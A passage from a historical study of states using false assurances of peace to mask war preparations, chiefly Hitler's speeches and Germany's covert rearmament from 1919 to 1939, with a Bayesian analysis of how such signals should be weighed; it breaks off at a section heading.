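# Reassurance as deception before war, from the 1930s to 2026

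## What deception by reassurance is, and how to weigh a statement

Deception by reassurance means telling another state that one wants peace with it while preparing to attack it. Governments have done this through speeches, treaty offers and talks that they kept open until they attacked. Germany's dealings with Poland in 1939 are a good first example because the Allies captured the secret orders, and prosecutors read them out at Nuremberg alongside Hitler's public statements.

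On 28 April 1939 Hitler complained to the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Poland had called up troops although Germany "had not thought of proceeding in any way against Poland", and said that the German intention to attack was "merely invented by the International Press". The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1945) shows that a British prosecutor quoted both remarks in court on 6 December 1945 and contrasted them with an order signed on 3 April 1939 by Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the High Command of the armed forces. In *Orders for planning the invasion of Poland*, Keitel and Hitler (1939) told the army, navy and air force to prepare an operation that could start at any time from 1 September, and to submit their plans by 1 May. German troops invaded Poland on 1 September.

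Judging how far the speech was a lie is harder than the prosecutor allowed. In an annex of 11 April, Hitler made the attack conditional. Germany would go on avoiding quarrels with Poland, but a "final settlement" might become necessary if the Poles turned threatening. A defender of the speech could call this one of the plans that every general staff keeps for wars its government hopes not to fight. According to the tribunal's judgment, in the text on the history site PHDN, Hitler announced a decision to attack at a meeting with the commanders on 23 May. His claim on 28 April not to have thought of moving against Poland was therefore false, since he had already ordered a timetable, but he may not yet have decided to attack. The Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, had the speech but none of these papers, and he had to judge how much the speech should change his estimate of what Germany would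 do.

### The terms

Strategic deception is a state's deliberate attempt to make a rival's leaders believe something false about whether, when, where or how it will attack. Strategic surprise is an attack for which the victim's leaders have not prepared, whether or not they had the information to foresee it. Either can occur without the other, since leaders sometimes ignore plain warnings and sometimes see through a trick. Reassurance is any words or acts, sincere or false, by which a state tries to convince another that it does not intend to attack.

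*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study that the US Naval Postgraduate School prepared for the CIA, distinguishes lying from deceiving. Someone who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied but has not deceived anyone. A deceiver wants the target to believe the story and act on it, and wants to benefit from that action. Daniel and Herbig complain that people call a deception successful once the target believes it, when they should judge it by whether the deceiver benefits. By that test the Reichstag speech did poorly. Britain had already promised on 31 March to support Poland, Poland had called up troops, and a week after the speech the Polish government sent a written reply defending its position.

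### Intent, capability, time and place

American planners define military deception as misleading enemy decision makers about one's "military capabilities, intentions, and operations" (quoted in Martin, 2008, *Military Deception Reconsidered*). Capability is what a state's forces can do, and a government hides it by hiding things such as factories, aircraft and divisions. Deception about operations concerns time and place. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other Mediterranean targets and then staged two postponements of the sham landings, so that the Germans were confused about the date as well as the location. In 1944 the Allies simulated a troop concentration in south-east England, and strong German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings for a second invasion that the Allies had not planned. On both occasions the Germans knew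 that the Allies meant to attack somewhere.

Reassurance is mostly about intent, meaning what a state plans to do with its forces. Intent is harder to check than the forces themselves, because no photograph can show it and a leader can change it overnight without moving any troops. Germany could hardly have hidden its army from Poland in 1939, but it did not need to do so to mislead Poland about its intent.

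### Hiding the true and showing the false

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two American students of deception, defined it as "the distortion of perceived reality". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, summarise their theory that a deceiver can only hide the true or show the false, and usually combines the two. A deceiver can hide the true by masking it (making it invisible), repackaging it (disguising it as something else) or dazzling the observer with confusion. A deceiver can show the false by mimicking a real thing, inventing a new one or setting up a decoy that draws attention elsewhere. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that uses this scheme to sort propaganda, credits the list of methods to a 1982 paper by Whaley.

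A false assurance both hides the real plan and presents a false picture. Keitel masked the Polish plan by issuing it top secret in five copies, and Hitler mimicked a leader who had no such plan. When preparations are too big to mask, the attacker has to repackage them with a cover story, a false but plausible explanation. In 1941 the Germans passed off their build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain.

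Daniel and Herbig instead sort deceptions by their effect on the victim. Some confuse the victim. In 1944 the Allies threatened so many coasts that Hitler kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that were needed more in France. In the terms the historian Roberta Wohlstetter used to write about Pearl Harbor, signals are the evidence that points to an attack and noise is the mass of irrelevant evidence around them. A confusing deception adds noise. Other deceptions mislead, making the victim sure of one wrong thing. Daniel and Herbig's purest case is the German campaign of 1941, which left Stalin "very decisive, and wrong", a phrase they take from Whaley.

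Reassurance aims to mislead, and it has an advantage over other misleading stories because its target usually believes it already. According to a 1980 CIA handbook quoted in Regens and Vandepeer's *Piercing the Veil of Darkness* (2023), keeping an opponent in an existing belief is generally easier than changing it. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel who served in Israeli military intelligence, makes the same argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point, with cases from 1941 to June 2025. Even an assurance that fails to convince may help the deceiver. Daniel and Herbig observe that misleading deceptions tend to decay into confusing ones, and a government unsure whether to trust a promise may put off mobilising until it knows more.

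### The forms reassurance takes

Reassurance comes in a handful of forms, and Germany used all of them on Poland within about six months.

- The peace speech. On 25 January 1939 the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, told an audience in Warsaw that both countries could look to the future with full confidence in their relations. Hitler praised German–Polish friendship in the Reichstag five days later, as Hitler had praised peace in general since 1933.
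- The treaty offer. In October 1938 Ribbentrop offered to extend the German–Polish agreement of 1934, in which both sides had renounced force, by twenty-five years and to guarantee Poland's frontiers. In exchange Germany wanted the Free City of Danzig and a road and railway across Polish territory. The Nuremberg prosecutors thought Germany had made the offer in order to have it refused.
- Continued negotiation. On 21 March 1939, six days after German troops entered Prague, Ribbentrop told the Polish ambassador that Hitler still wanted good relations and a thorough talk with Beck.
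- The flat denial, in public or in private. Hitler assured Beck on 5 January that there would be no *faits accomplis* in Danzig. Six weeks earlier Keitel had ordered preparations to occupy the city by surprise.
- The display of routine, in which a state goes on looking as it looks in peacetime. The April orders ruled out a general mobilisation, open or camouflaged, until the eve of the attack, and required the navy's precautions against the Western powers to be inconspicuous.

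### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that wants peace will gladly make a statement like Hitler's, and a government about to attack has at least as much reason to. Theorists of signalling call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A costly signal is an act that an aggressor would lose more by taking than a peaceful state would, such as giving up forces or admitting inspectors. A state that scraps its bridging equipment loses little if it means to stay at home and a great deal if it means to cross a river next spring. A lavish state visit is expensive, but it costs both kinds of government the same, so the host learns very little from it about the other government's intentions.

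A state planning to attack can easily make reassuring speeches and denials. Treaties seem more reliable, because a state that breaks one may find it harder to get the next one signed, but an aggressor can often shift the blame. On the day of the Reichstag speech, the German government declared that Poland had voided the 1934 agreement by its understanding with Britain. Routine military behaviour is especially misleading. Hitler supported his denial of 28 April by saying that Germany had not called up a single man, which sounded like something a state preparing for war could not afford to do. But under the April orders, Germany would not have called up its reserves by then even if it was certain to attack, because the first available troops were to take up positions without waiting for the mobilised units. A Polish officer therefore could not have judged from the lack of mobilisation whether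 Germany would attack.

### The odds rule

That comparison can be put into numbers. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard result in probability for revising an estimate in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds are the estimate before the new evidence, and they should start from the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in comparable situations. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the state plans an attack than if it does not. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is coming as when it is not, the movement has a ratio of 2. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes tests of the rule at the CIA, where analysts judged only the likelihood ratio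 of each new item and a machine did the multiplying.

Suppose that the prior chance of attack is 5%, and that 90% of peaceful states and 80% of attackers issue an assurance. (These figures are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or about 0.89, so an assurance lowers the chance of attack from 5% to about 4.5%. In a thousand such situations, 50 would involve an attacker, and 40 of those attackers would give assurances. The other 950 would be peaceful, and 855 of them would also give assurances. Of the 895 assurances, 40 would be false, or about 4.5%.

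Suppose that, instead of the assurance, there were a signal that 60% of peaceful states but only 10% of attackers would send. The ratio would drop to one sixth. Five attackers and 570 peaceful states would send the signal, so the chance that a sender will attack would fall to about 0.9%.

In the same thousand cases, ten attackers and 95 peaceful states give no assurance, so the chance of attack is about 9.5% when an expected assurance does not arrive. On these figures, silence is as strong a sign of attack as Zlotnick's troops on the border, and much stronger evidence than the promise would have been. The same should be true of any courtesy that nearly everybody observes, since its absence is more informative than its presence.

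A false assurance changes the estimate by only half a percentage point in this calculation, but it also affects how the victim interprets all the other evidence. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds of war by 32 and raise a 5% chance to about 63%. If the victim instead accepts that the troops are on exercise, or are there to add weight to a negotiation, each item becomes nearly as likely in peace as in war. Its ratio falls towards 1, and the estimate stays near 5%. Zlotnick describes this happening without any deceiver. An analyst who already thinks that a big power is only putting pressure on a small neighbour will find troop movements "almost as likely under the no-invasion hypothesis", and will learn almost nothing from them. A cover story gives the analyst that belief. Reassurance probably does its serious damage this way, which is also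 why the Magruder principle, the handbook's name for its advice about existing beliefs, fits it so well.

Even a sincere assurance becomes weaker evidence each month, because governments reconsider. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick remarks that an analyst might think well or badly of communists' honour and still not treat any government's assurance as a permanent commitment. The speaker may also not have finished deciding, as Hitler's conditional plan of April 1939 shows.

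Bayes' rule helps only if analysts can supply sensible ratios. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a CIA trial in the late summer of 1969, when several intelligence officers feared that the Soviet Union would attack China within the month. Six senior analysts began with estimates of the chance of an attack that ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they listed the relevant events and judged how likely each would have been with and without a coming war. No attack came, so lower estimates were better, and for five of the six the rule gave lower estimates than their own intuition. One month without an attack is weak evidence for the method, and Fisk claims only that it made the analysts' reasoning visible. The clearest disagreement it exposed was over a reassuring event, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking in September. One analyst judged the visit irrelevant to the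 chance of war, while another took it as a strong sign that there would be none.

Settling that dispute would require knowing how often leaders make such visits before attacking and how often they make them with no attack in mind. Histories of surprise attack help only with the first question. Studying only the assurances that ended in war creates a selection effect, because it leaves out the sincere ones and can make a promise of peace look like evidence of an attack.

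## German rearmament and Hitler's peace speeches, 1919 to 1936

German governments had been misleading foreigners about their armed forces for twenty years before Hitler denied that he meant to attack Poland. The elected governments of the Weimar Republic began the practice by hiding weapons and training. Hitler inherited their methods and added the peace speeches, which started within days of his appointment as chancellor and continued as he broke each treaty. Enough of his private remarks from those years survive to compare with the speeches.

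### Evading the Versailles limits

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers and forbade conscription, tanks, submarines and an air force. A commission of Allied officers in Berlin monitored compliance. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), an article for the CIA's journal, describes the evasion of the aircraft ban, which started as private smuggling. Anthony Fokker, a Dutch manufacturer who had built Germany's best wartime fighter, the D.VII, hid aircraft in barns and sent 120 D.VIIs and 400 engines to Holland by train, under tarpaulins. He left a few airframes for the inspectors to find so they would not suspect that anything was missing.

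Allied inspectors made more than 800 visits in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, but staff at many of the sites knew they were coming. The German Defence Ministry ran a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, whose staff obstructed the inspectors. Its commander had been astonished that the Allies allowed such an office. The inspectors also lost time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that turned into machine guns.

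Much of the forbidden training took place in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. After secret agreements with the Soviet government in 1922, the German army trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk. It formally discharged the officers it sent there, disguised the aircraft as mail planes and cleared the parts through a special customs office, away from the usual border crossings. It later had a tank school at Kazan and a poison-gas testing ground near the Volga. In Germany, the state airline and supposed advertising squadrons took on 120 former military pilots. The Defence Ministry overstated the price of labour and spare parts in its budget requests and spent the difference on the secret programmes.

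The Allies withdrew the commission in January 1927. In their final report, the inspectors wrote that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done all it could to obstruct them. The inspectors had no single decisive proof, and Britain and France did nothing. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Spying on the Reich*, the League of Nations took over supervision. In practice, Gordon writes, only military attachés were left to watch, and the Germans built new airfields in areas the attachés seldom visited.

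Germany admitted inspectors for seven years and rearmed throughout, although admitting inspectors is a standard example of a costly signal. It often knew where they would go next, and it had sent its pilots to a country they could not enter. Having lost a war, Germany could not refuse the inspectors, so admitting them was not evidence of its intentions. Earlier German governments with no plan of conquest had also violated the treaty, so foreign observers who caught Germany violating it under Hitler in the 1930s could assume he was continuing their policy.

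### The generals in February, the Reichstag in May

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 3 February he spoke to the senior commanders over dinner, and one of them, General Curt Liebmann, took notes. According to the notes, Hitler put rebuilding the armed forces first and thought it too early to say how Germany would use them. It might fight for export markets or, probably better, conquer living space in the East and Germanise it ruthlessly. The historian Richard Evans is less tentative in his timeline in *Nazi Foreign Policy*. He writes that Hitler told the officers he would invade eastern Europe once rearmament was complete and expel scores of millions of Slavs.

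Liebmann also recorded Hitler's warning that the most dangerous time would be the build-up itself, because it would show whether France had statesmen. If it had, France would attack before Germany had time to rearm, presumably together with its allies in the East. Hitler therefore needed several years in which the French saw no reason to hurry. On 8 February he ruled that every publicly funded job scheme must serve rearmament. Krupp started building tanks that year and reported them as tractors.

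On 17 May Hitler addressed the Reichstag. The Disarmament Conference at Geneva was discussing a British plan, and President Roosevelt had just sent a message in support of peace. Two members of Hitler's government had alarmed foreign opinion, one by glorifying death in battle and the other by announcing that Germany would complete its armaments whatever Geneva decided, but Hitler took the opposite line. Ohio State University's *Hitler on peace*, a list of his public assurances drawn from a 1942 edition of his speeches, includes extracts in which he argued that a new European war would end in communist chaos and that no victory could justify the sacrifices. He said Germany would renounce offensive weapons if the rest of the world did, and would sign any non-aggression pact. He also said, "We therefore have no use for the idea of Germanization", although he had recommended Germanization to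 the generals fourteen weeks earlier.

The two remarks did not strictly contradict each other. Hitler publicly rejected turning Poles and Frenchmen into Germans, while privately he wanted the Poles' land without the Poles. A careful listener could have noticed that refusing to assimilate his neighbours was not a promise to leave them where they were, but very few people in 1933 would have thought that he might remove them.

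Some readers noticed the flaw in Hitler's disarmament offer. *Hitler's "Peace" Speech* (1933), an editorial published five days after the speech in the Gisborne Times, a small New Zealand daily, called the offer perfectly safe for him to make, since no other nation could scrap all its weapons. The writer thought Germany's real position was that everyone else must disarm to its level or let it rearm to theirs. He hoped the speech had improved the atmosphere, but wanted to see action at Geneva before he believed it.

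That account, written long before the term existed, accurately describes cheap talk. A government gives up nothing by making a promise that binds it only if others do something they will not do. Some British papers proposed taking Hitler at his word. This would at least have tested him, because someone whose false offer is accepted must either honour it or back out in public. But France had the most to lose if the test failed, and the powers never presented him with an agreed plan.

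### Out of the League, and a promise to Poland

On 14 October 1933 Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference and announced that it would leave the League of Nations. The same day Hitler declared that Germany would gladly destroy its last machine gun and discharge its last soldier if the other nations did the same. In a radio speech that evening he thanked the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, for his conciliatory words, and said that young Germans marched in ranks only to keep communism down.

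The French were Hitler's most important audience, and they were nervous; *Le Figaro* had written on 31 January that he meant war. Von Schramm (1961), in *Hitlers psychologischer Angriff auf Frankreich*, describes the effort to calm them. Hitler gave an interview to the *Daily Mail* on 19 October and then received Fernand de Brinon, a respected French journalist who had been close to the architects of the Franco-German reconciliation of the 1920s. Hitler had spent years denouncing that reconciliation, but he praised it in *Le Matin* of 23 November and said that Germany had given up Alsace-Lorraine for good. Earlier in the year, according to Evans, he had told two American businessmen privately that he intended to annex it. Von Schramm thinks the campaign paralysed the French will to resist, but French reluctance to fight had plenty of other causes. He was writing a Cold War warning, often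 invoking Lenin and Khrushchev, and he makes Hitler's instinct sound almost supernatural.

Poland accepted Hitler's next offer, and in January 1934 the two countries signed a declaration renouncing force against each other for ten years. This was a real concession by Hitler, since hardly any German politician accepted the Polish frontier, and it also weakened the French alliances around Germany. On 28 February, Hitler told leaders of the army, the SA and the SS that by 1942 the economy would need living space in the East, and that "short, decisive blows" to the West and then to the East might be necessary.

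Germany kept the declaration for more than five years. But a Germany that planned to attack around 1942 had every reason to keep its eastern border quiet in the meantime, and a state's good behaviour while it is too weak to attack is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Still, by 1938 a Polish diplomat could point to a promise that Hitler had kept despite some political damage to himself, which looked like much better evidence than a speech.

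### What London knew

The British knew about Germany's military aircraft. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966), a thesis based on published documents, shows that German officials made little effort to hide them. In June 1933 an official of the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché, Group Captain Herring, that secrecy was useless because mistakes were bound to happen. The official retracted the remark when London protested. Herring suspected that the Germans had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react. On another occasion, Herring mentioned some new express mail planes, and the wife of a German aviation official replied that she supposed he meant the new single-seat fighters.

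People in Britain disagreed about how many aircraft there were, and much of the disagreement came from counting different things.

| Who, and when | Figure | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Air Ministry, start of 1933 | at least 127 | high-powered aircraft fit for military use |
| Foreign Office memorandum, February 1934 | 338 | military types, 62 of them still under construction |
| Air Ministry, early 1934 | about 250 | airliners and other commercial planes that Germany could convert |
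| Seymour Cocks MP, February 1934 | 1,000 to 1,200 | transports that could become bombers, and light planes that could become fighters |
| Captain Guest MP, March 1934 | 1,099 | civil aircraft ready for instant conversion |
| Captain Guest MP, July 1934 | 1,800 | the same |
| Lord Rothermere's newspapers | about 2,400 | convertible aircraft |

German factories delivered 368 aircraft of all kinds in 1933 and 1,968 in 1934, many of them trainers, by the figures that historians of the Luftwaffe generally use. The official memorandum's count for February 1934 was therefore sensible, and Purves concludes that the government was usually nearer the truth than Parliament or the press. But the count could not show officials how fast the number was growing, and within a year of the memorandum Germany had built several times as many aircraft as it listed.

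Estimates of the army, by contrast, overstated its strength. Von Schramm puts its real strength at about 110,000 men in October 1933 and 240,000 a year later. In the spring of 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain, the French minister of war, credited Germany with more than three million. He was counting all the men it could call on in a war, including veterans still fit to serve and the paramilitary leagues, so his figure is not directly comparable with von Schramm's. But hardly any of these men had modern weapons or recent training, and von Schramm believes that such numbers helped keep the French cabinet from acting in 1935 and 1936.

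Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, distrusted the British Air Ministry. He had his own informants in Germany, including one inside the German Air Ministry. He and a colleague, Ralph Wigram, passed what they learned to newspapers and to Winston Churchill, then a backbencher. Churchill had told the Commons on 8 March 1934 that Germany was arming fast and that no one would stop it. On 19 March 1935, in a passage from the Churchill Archives Centre's *Churchill warns of German rearmament*, he admitted that he could not get the German spending figures. He pointed instead to Dessau, home of the Junkers aircraft works, where the population had grown by 13,000 in a year. He said the new residents were not necessarily all workers, but the number gave an idea of the scale, and Junkers was only one of several big manufacturers.

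This was shrewd, and no peace speech could affect it, but it was evidence only of capability. Few informed people in Britain in 1934 doubted that Germany was rearming, which *The Times* had reported in January. The argument was about why. Purves finds that most observers thought Germany wanted recognition as a great power, free of the Versailles restrictions, and that its weak economy would limit the build-up. Hitler's speeches supported this view. He never pretended to be content with 100,000 men, but said he wanted equal rights and peace. If that was true, new fighters were to be expected. A government that accepted this cover story could watch the Luftwaffe grow without thinking war much more likely.

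*The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark 2010, first published in 1985) takes a harsher view than Purves and blames faulty assessments for much of appeasement. Wark divides British intelligence on Nazi Germany into phases. German secrecy hampered collection up to 1935. A honeymoon period followed in 1935 and 1936, then pessimism until the autumn of 1938, and finally a late and misplaced confidence. Purves had no access to the British archives, and his documents have a gap from June 1934 to February 1938, so Wark is the better guide to anything after the middle of 1934. The two accounts are compatible for the earlier months, because the Air Ministry could count aircraft correctly and still misjudge the government that was ordering them. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo later found that other intelligence services were similarly attached to military inventories.

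### From hiding strength to exaggerating it

In March 1935 Simon, the British foreign secretary, was due in Berlin when London published a white paper critical of German rearmament. Hitler postponed the visit, saying he had a cold. While it was on hold, the German government announced that it had an air force, which it had previously kept secret, and on 16 March it brought back conscription for an army of 500,000. In the proclamation, the government assured other countries that Germany wanted only enough power to safeguard its own peace and therefore Europe's.

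The meeting with the British took place a few weeks late, though Gordon writes that it never did. *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* (Hoerber, 2009) cites the British notes of the talks on 25 and 26 March. Hitler falsely told Simon and his colleague Anthony Eden that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. The new He-51 and Ar-65 fighters had no suitable weapons yet. To support Hitler's claim, the Luftwaffe held mass flypasts in which it passed off repainted transport planes as new bombers. It also showed off a very fast, handmade Dornier bomber that its builders could not mass-produce at the same quality. Gordon suspects that the German Air Ministry had not been ready to go public.

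Vansittart, who wanted Britain to rearm, helped Hitler's bluff by releasing the claim to the newspapers without the government's permission. The claim helped Hitler by making an attack on Germany look dangerous, and it helped Vansittart by making British rearmament look urgent, so neither had much reason to question it. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, who led the Conservatives in the coalition government, had assured the Commons that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe. On 22 May 1935 he told the House that his forecast of German growth had been completely wrong. Fear of bombing also made the claim easier to believe. Clement Attlee, later the Labour prime minister, had told the Commons in 1934 that the air would decide any future war and that no one could argue about it.

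While its forces were tiny, Germany had most to fear from their discovery. Once a rival knew about them, the danger was that it would learn how weak they still were, so Germany gained by exaggerating its strength. Hitler had begun mixing threats with his assurances before the announcement. In January 1935 he said that Germany would never break the peace and that anyone who attacked it would fall on a hornets' nest. Germany also continued to hide its military spending. The published military budget for 1936 was about 340 million marks, and the secret one was over three billion. Exaggerating the air force discouraged an attack on Germany, while hiding the budget disguised how fast Hitler was preparing an attack of his own. Gordon is struck by how quickly British estimates of German strength went from too low to too high, and the high estimates still influenced the British at Munich in 1938.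 He also reports Roberta Wohlstetter's suggestion that officials had kept the figures low for years because higher ones would have obliged the government to act.

On 21 May 1935 Hitler gave the most persuasive of the peace speeches. Ohio State University's list has ten passages from it. He promised peace and argued from Nazi doctrine that war was pointless. He said that ruling an alien people weakened the victor, that Europe had no empty land left to win, and that a higher birth rate would give Germany more people in a few years than any conquest. He offered to abolish the heaviest guns and tanks and to limit his navy to 35% of the size of Britain's. He also promised to respect the Treaty of Locarno (1925), which kept German troops out of the Rhineland, for as long as the other signatories did.

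The American correspondent William Shirer, who disliked the regime, was in the hall for the speech. Facing History's *Rearming Germany*, a teaching text, quotes his recollection that he left convinced that Hitler "really wanted peace" and had made the West a serious offer. The speech may have persuaded him because a motive that fits a speaker's known beliefs is easier to accept than a change of heart.

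### The naval agreement

Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned German rearmament at Stresa on 11 April 1935. On 18 June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a surface fleet 35% the size of the British one and, in time, an equal number of submarines. The agreement set aside the naval clauses of Versailles, a goal set out in the German negotiators' guidelines, and broke up the front formed at Stresa.

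Hoerber argues that the British signed the naval agreement for respectable reasons. They had long tried to limit navies by treaty, and they wanted to bring Germany back among the European powers as an equal. He thinks Hitler saw the agreement as a step towards a lasting alliance between two "Aryan" nations. If that is right, Hitler was fairly sincere towards Britain, but the agreement still helped him prepare for war because he expected a friendly Britain to give him a free hand on the Continent. A British negotiator who relied on Hitler's sincerity to predict his actions would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

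The ship lists in Hoerber's notes show how little the limit restrained Germany. For almost four years, Hitler got credit for not building ships that he could not have built anyway. The British Commonwealth was allowed 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels, which gave Germany about 184,000. By April 1939 Germany had completed about 126,000 tons, including two battleships from before the First World War. The *Bismarck* and the *Tirpitz* would have taken it over the limit, but they were not ready until 1940 and 1941. Hitler renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, in the speech in which he denied any thought of attacking Poland.

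### The Rhineland

In February 1936 a French writer, Bertrand de Jouvenel, asked Hitler why he had never corrected the passages against France in his 1920s book *Mein Kampf*. Hitler replied that he was a politician, not a writer, and would make his corrections in the great book of history. The interview appeared in Paris on 28 February. On 7 March German troops entered the Rhineland, breaking the treaties of Versailles and Locarno. Hitler blamed France's new treaty with the Soviet Union.

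Hitler's offers, announced the same day, included a demilitarised zone on both sides of the frontier, twenty-five-year non-aggression pacts with France and Belgium, an air pact, pacts with Germany's eastern neighbours and a return to the League. A zone on both sides would have required France to abandon its main fortifications, so he could be sure the French would refuse it. The other offers replaced a treaty he had just broken with promises of the same kind. Over the next three weeks he made at least six more public declarations of peace. On 14 March he said that one year of good births did more for Germany than any war, and that neither threats nor warnings would turn him from his path.

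Most of Hitler's generals had opposed moving into the Rhineland, since they expected the French to beat their half-trained troops within hours. But the French government overestimated the German force, the British public was indifferent, and neither country acted. Evans observes that, as they saw it, Germany had only recovered control of its own territory. Every step from 1933 to 1936 could be read that way, and the offer Hitler attached to each one encouraged that reading. By the middle of 1936 Germany had nearly 800,000 soldiers, an acknowledged air force, a legal navy and control of its own frontier. If equality was really the aim, the demands should have ended about then. But that summer Hitler ordered the economy to be ready for war within four years.

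### Goebbels on the danger zone

On 5 April 1940, four days before Germany attacked Denmark and Norway, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, gave a group of German journalists a confidential talk that historians often cite. *Joseph Goebbels Speaks to the Editors-in-Chief of the German Press (1940)*, from German History in Documents and Images, explains that his ministry used such press conferences to censor newspapers in advance, and threatened those who strayed. Goebbels said the Nazis' opponents at home had let the party survive its period of danger because they believed its oath to act legally, and foreign governments had then made the same mistake. He said a French premier in 1933 should have declared that the new chancellor was the man who wrote *Mein Kampf*, that France could not tolerate such a neighbour, and that either he must go or France would march. Nobody did so, he said,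 and by the time the war came Germany was better armed than its enemies.

Goebbels had an interest in making seven years of improvisation sound like a plan. But he did not invent the fear of a French attack afterwards, because Liebmann had recorded it in February 1933, when nobody knew whether France would march. Goebbels' advice to the French also had some merit. *Mein Kampf* called for a final reckoning with France as the means to expansion elsewhere. Hitler wrote that when he had nothing to gain by reassuring Paris, so it was better evidence of his intentions than the assurances he gave later, when he needed to be believed.

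Mein Kampf may not have been good enough evidence to start a war on, since plenty of extremists have written violent books and governed more cautiously. France had also sent troops into Germany once already, in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr to collect unpaid reparations. It got little money and ended up with Britain and the United States against it.

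## From the Hossbach meeting to the occupation of Prague, 1937 to 1939

France did not take military action against Germany in 1933, and between March 1938 and March 1939 Germany absorbed, without a war, Austria, then the Sudetenland (the German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia), then the rest of the Czech lands. Hitler's assurances during that year were more specific than his earlier peace speeches. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, received the most important of these assurances. He wrote to his sisters every week, so historians can check what he believed.

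### The Hossbach memorandum

On 5 November 1937 Hitler spent more than four hours with his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the army, navy and air force. Five days later his military adjutant wrote up the meeting in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937), which records that Hitler asked his listeners to treat his remarks as his last will and testament if he died. Hitler argued that Germany could not feed itself from its own soil or depend on imports that crossed seas the British controlled. He said it needed farmland in Europe and would have to take it by force.

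Hitler meant to use force by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that other countries' rearmament would erode Germany's lead. He would act sooner if civil strife paralysed the French army, or if France became tied down in a war with another state, which he thought possible as early as 1938. His first targets were Austria and Czechoslovakia. He estimated that they would supply food for five or six million people once Germany had forced two million people out of Czechoslovakia and one million out of Austria.

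Hitler also told the meeting that Britain almost certainly, and France probably, had already "tacitly written off the Czechs". He was nearly right. Two weeks later Lord Halifax, a senior British minister, told him that Britain could accept changes in Austria, Czechoslovakia and Danzig if they came about peacefully. Chamberlain wrote to his sister Ida on 26 November that he saw no reason not to offer Germany a bargain. Germany would promise not to use force against the Austrians and Czechs, and Britain would promise not to use force to prevent changes that Germany could get peacefully.

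The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the head of the army, Werner von Fritsch, objected that Germany must not find itself at war with Britain and France. By early February 1938 Hitler had got rid of both, using a scandal about Blomberg's wife and a false accusation against Fritsch. He replaced the foreign minister at the same time.

At Nuremberg an American prosecutor introduced Hossbach's notes as among the "most striking and revealing" of the captured documents, according to the transcript on PHDN (1945). Historians have been more cautious, partly because the notes were not a verbatim record and the prosecutors had only a copy of a copy. *A Blueprint for World War?*, by Wright and Stafford, traces the meeting not to Hitler but to the service chiefs, who were angry that a steel shortage was delaying rearmament. Their quarrel over steel gave Hitler a reason to talk in grand terms about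 what it was for.

The editorial note that introduces the English text goes too far in finding an "incontrovertible intention" to start a European war as soon as possible. Hitler hoped to take two small countries while the great powers stayed out, and neither of the events that he said would bring the date forward ever happened. In December 1937, however, the armed forces' planners rewrote *Case Green*, their plan for Czechoslovakia, to provide for an offensive war once Germany was fully prepared. The notes are therefore fairly good evidence that Hitler aimed to take the two countries by force, which no peace speech of those years had admitted, but they are poor evidence of when he planned to do it.

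### Austria, and a denial that was true

In May 1935 Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany did not wish to annex Austria. German troops marched in on 12 March 1938. Hitler (1939), in *Excerpts from Hitler's Speech before the first "Greater German Reichstag"*, said that he had been asked to send them to prevent turmoil, but Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had dictated the request by telephone to a German agent in Vienna. On the eve of the invasion Göring also gave the Czechoslovak minister in Berlin his word of honour that Czechoslovakia had nothing to fear.

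Over the weekend of 20 May 1938 the Czechoslovak government, alarmed by reports of German troops massing, called up some of its reserves. Germany truthfully denied the reports. In a draft of *Case Green* dated 20 May, Hitler said that he did not intend to attack in the immediate future without provocation. Britain and France warned him anyway, and foreign newspapers reported that he had backed down. On 30 May he signed a new version, which began with his "unalterable decision" to smash Czechoslovakia by military action in the near future. Keitel ordered the forces to be ready by 1 October.

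Hitler told the Reichstag in January 1939 that he had twice assured the Czechoslovak president, Edvard Beneš, that Germany had not mobilised a single soldier, and that the humiliation had led him on 28 May to order preparations for an attack on 2 October. He had an interest in presenting the planned attack as a response to an insult, and the December revision of the plan shows that the idea was older. But he probably did bring the date forward in anger. If so, anyone who had investigated the May denial and found it honest would have had more reason to trust the next one, even though it was less trustworthy.

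### How the threat and the assurance worked together

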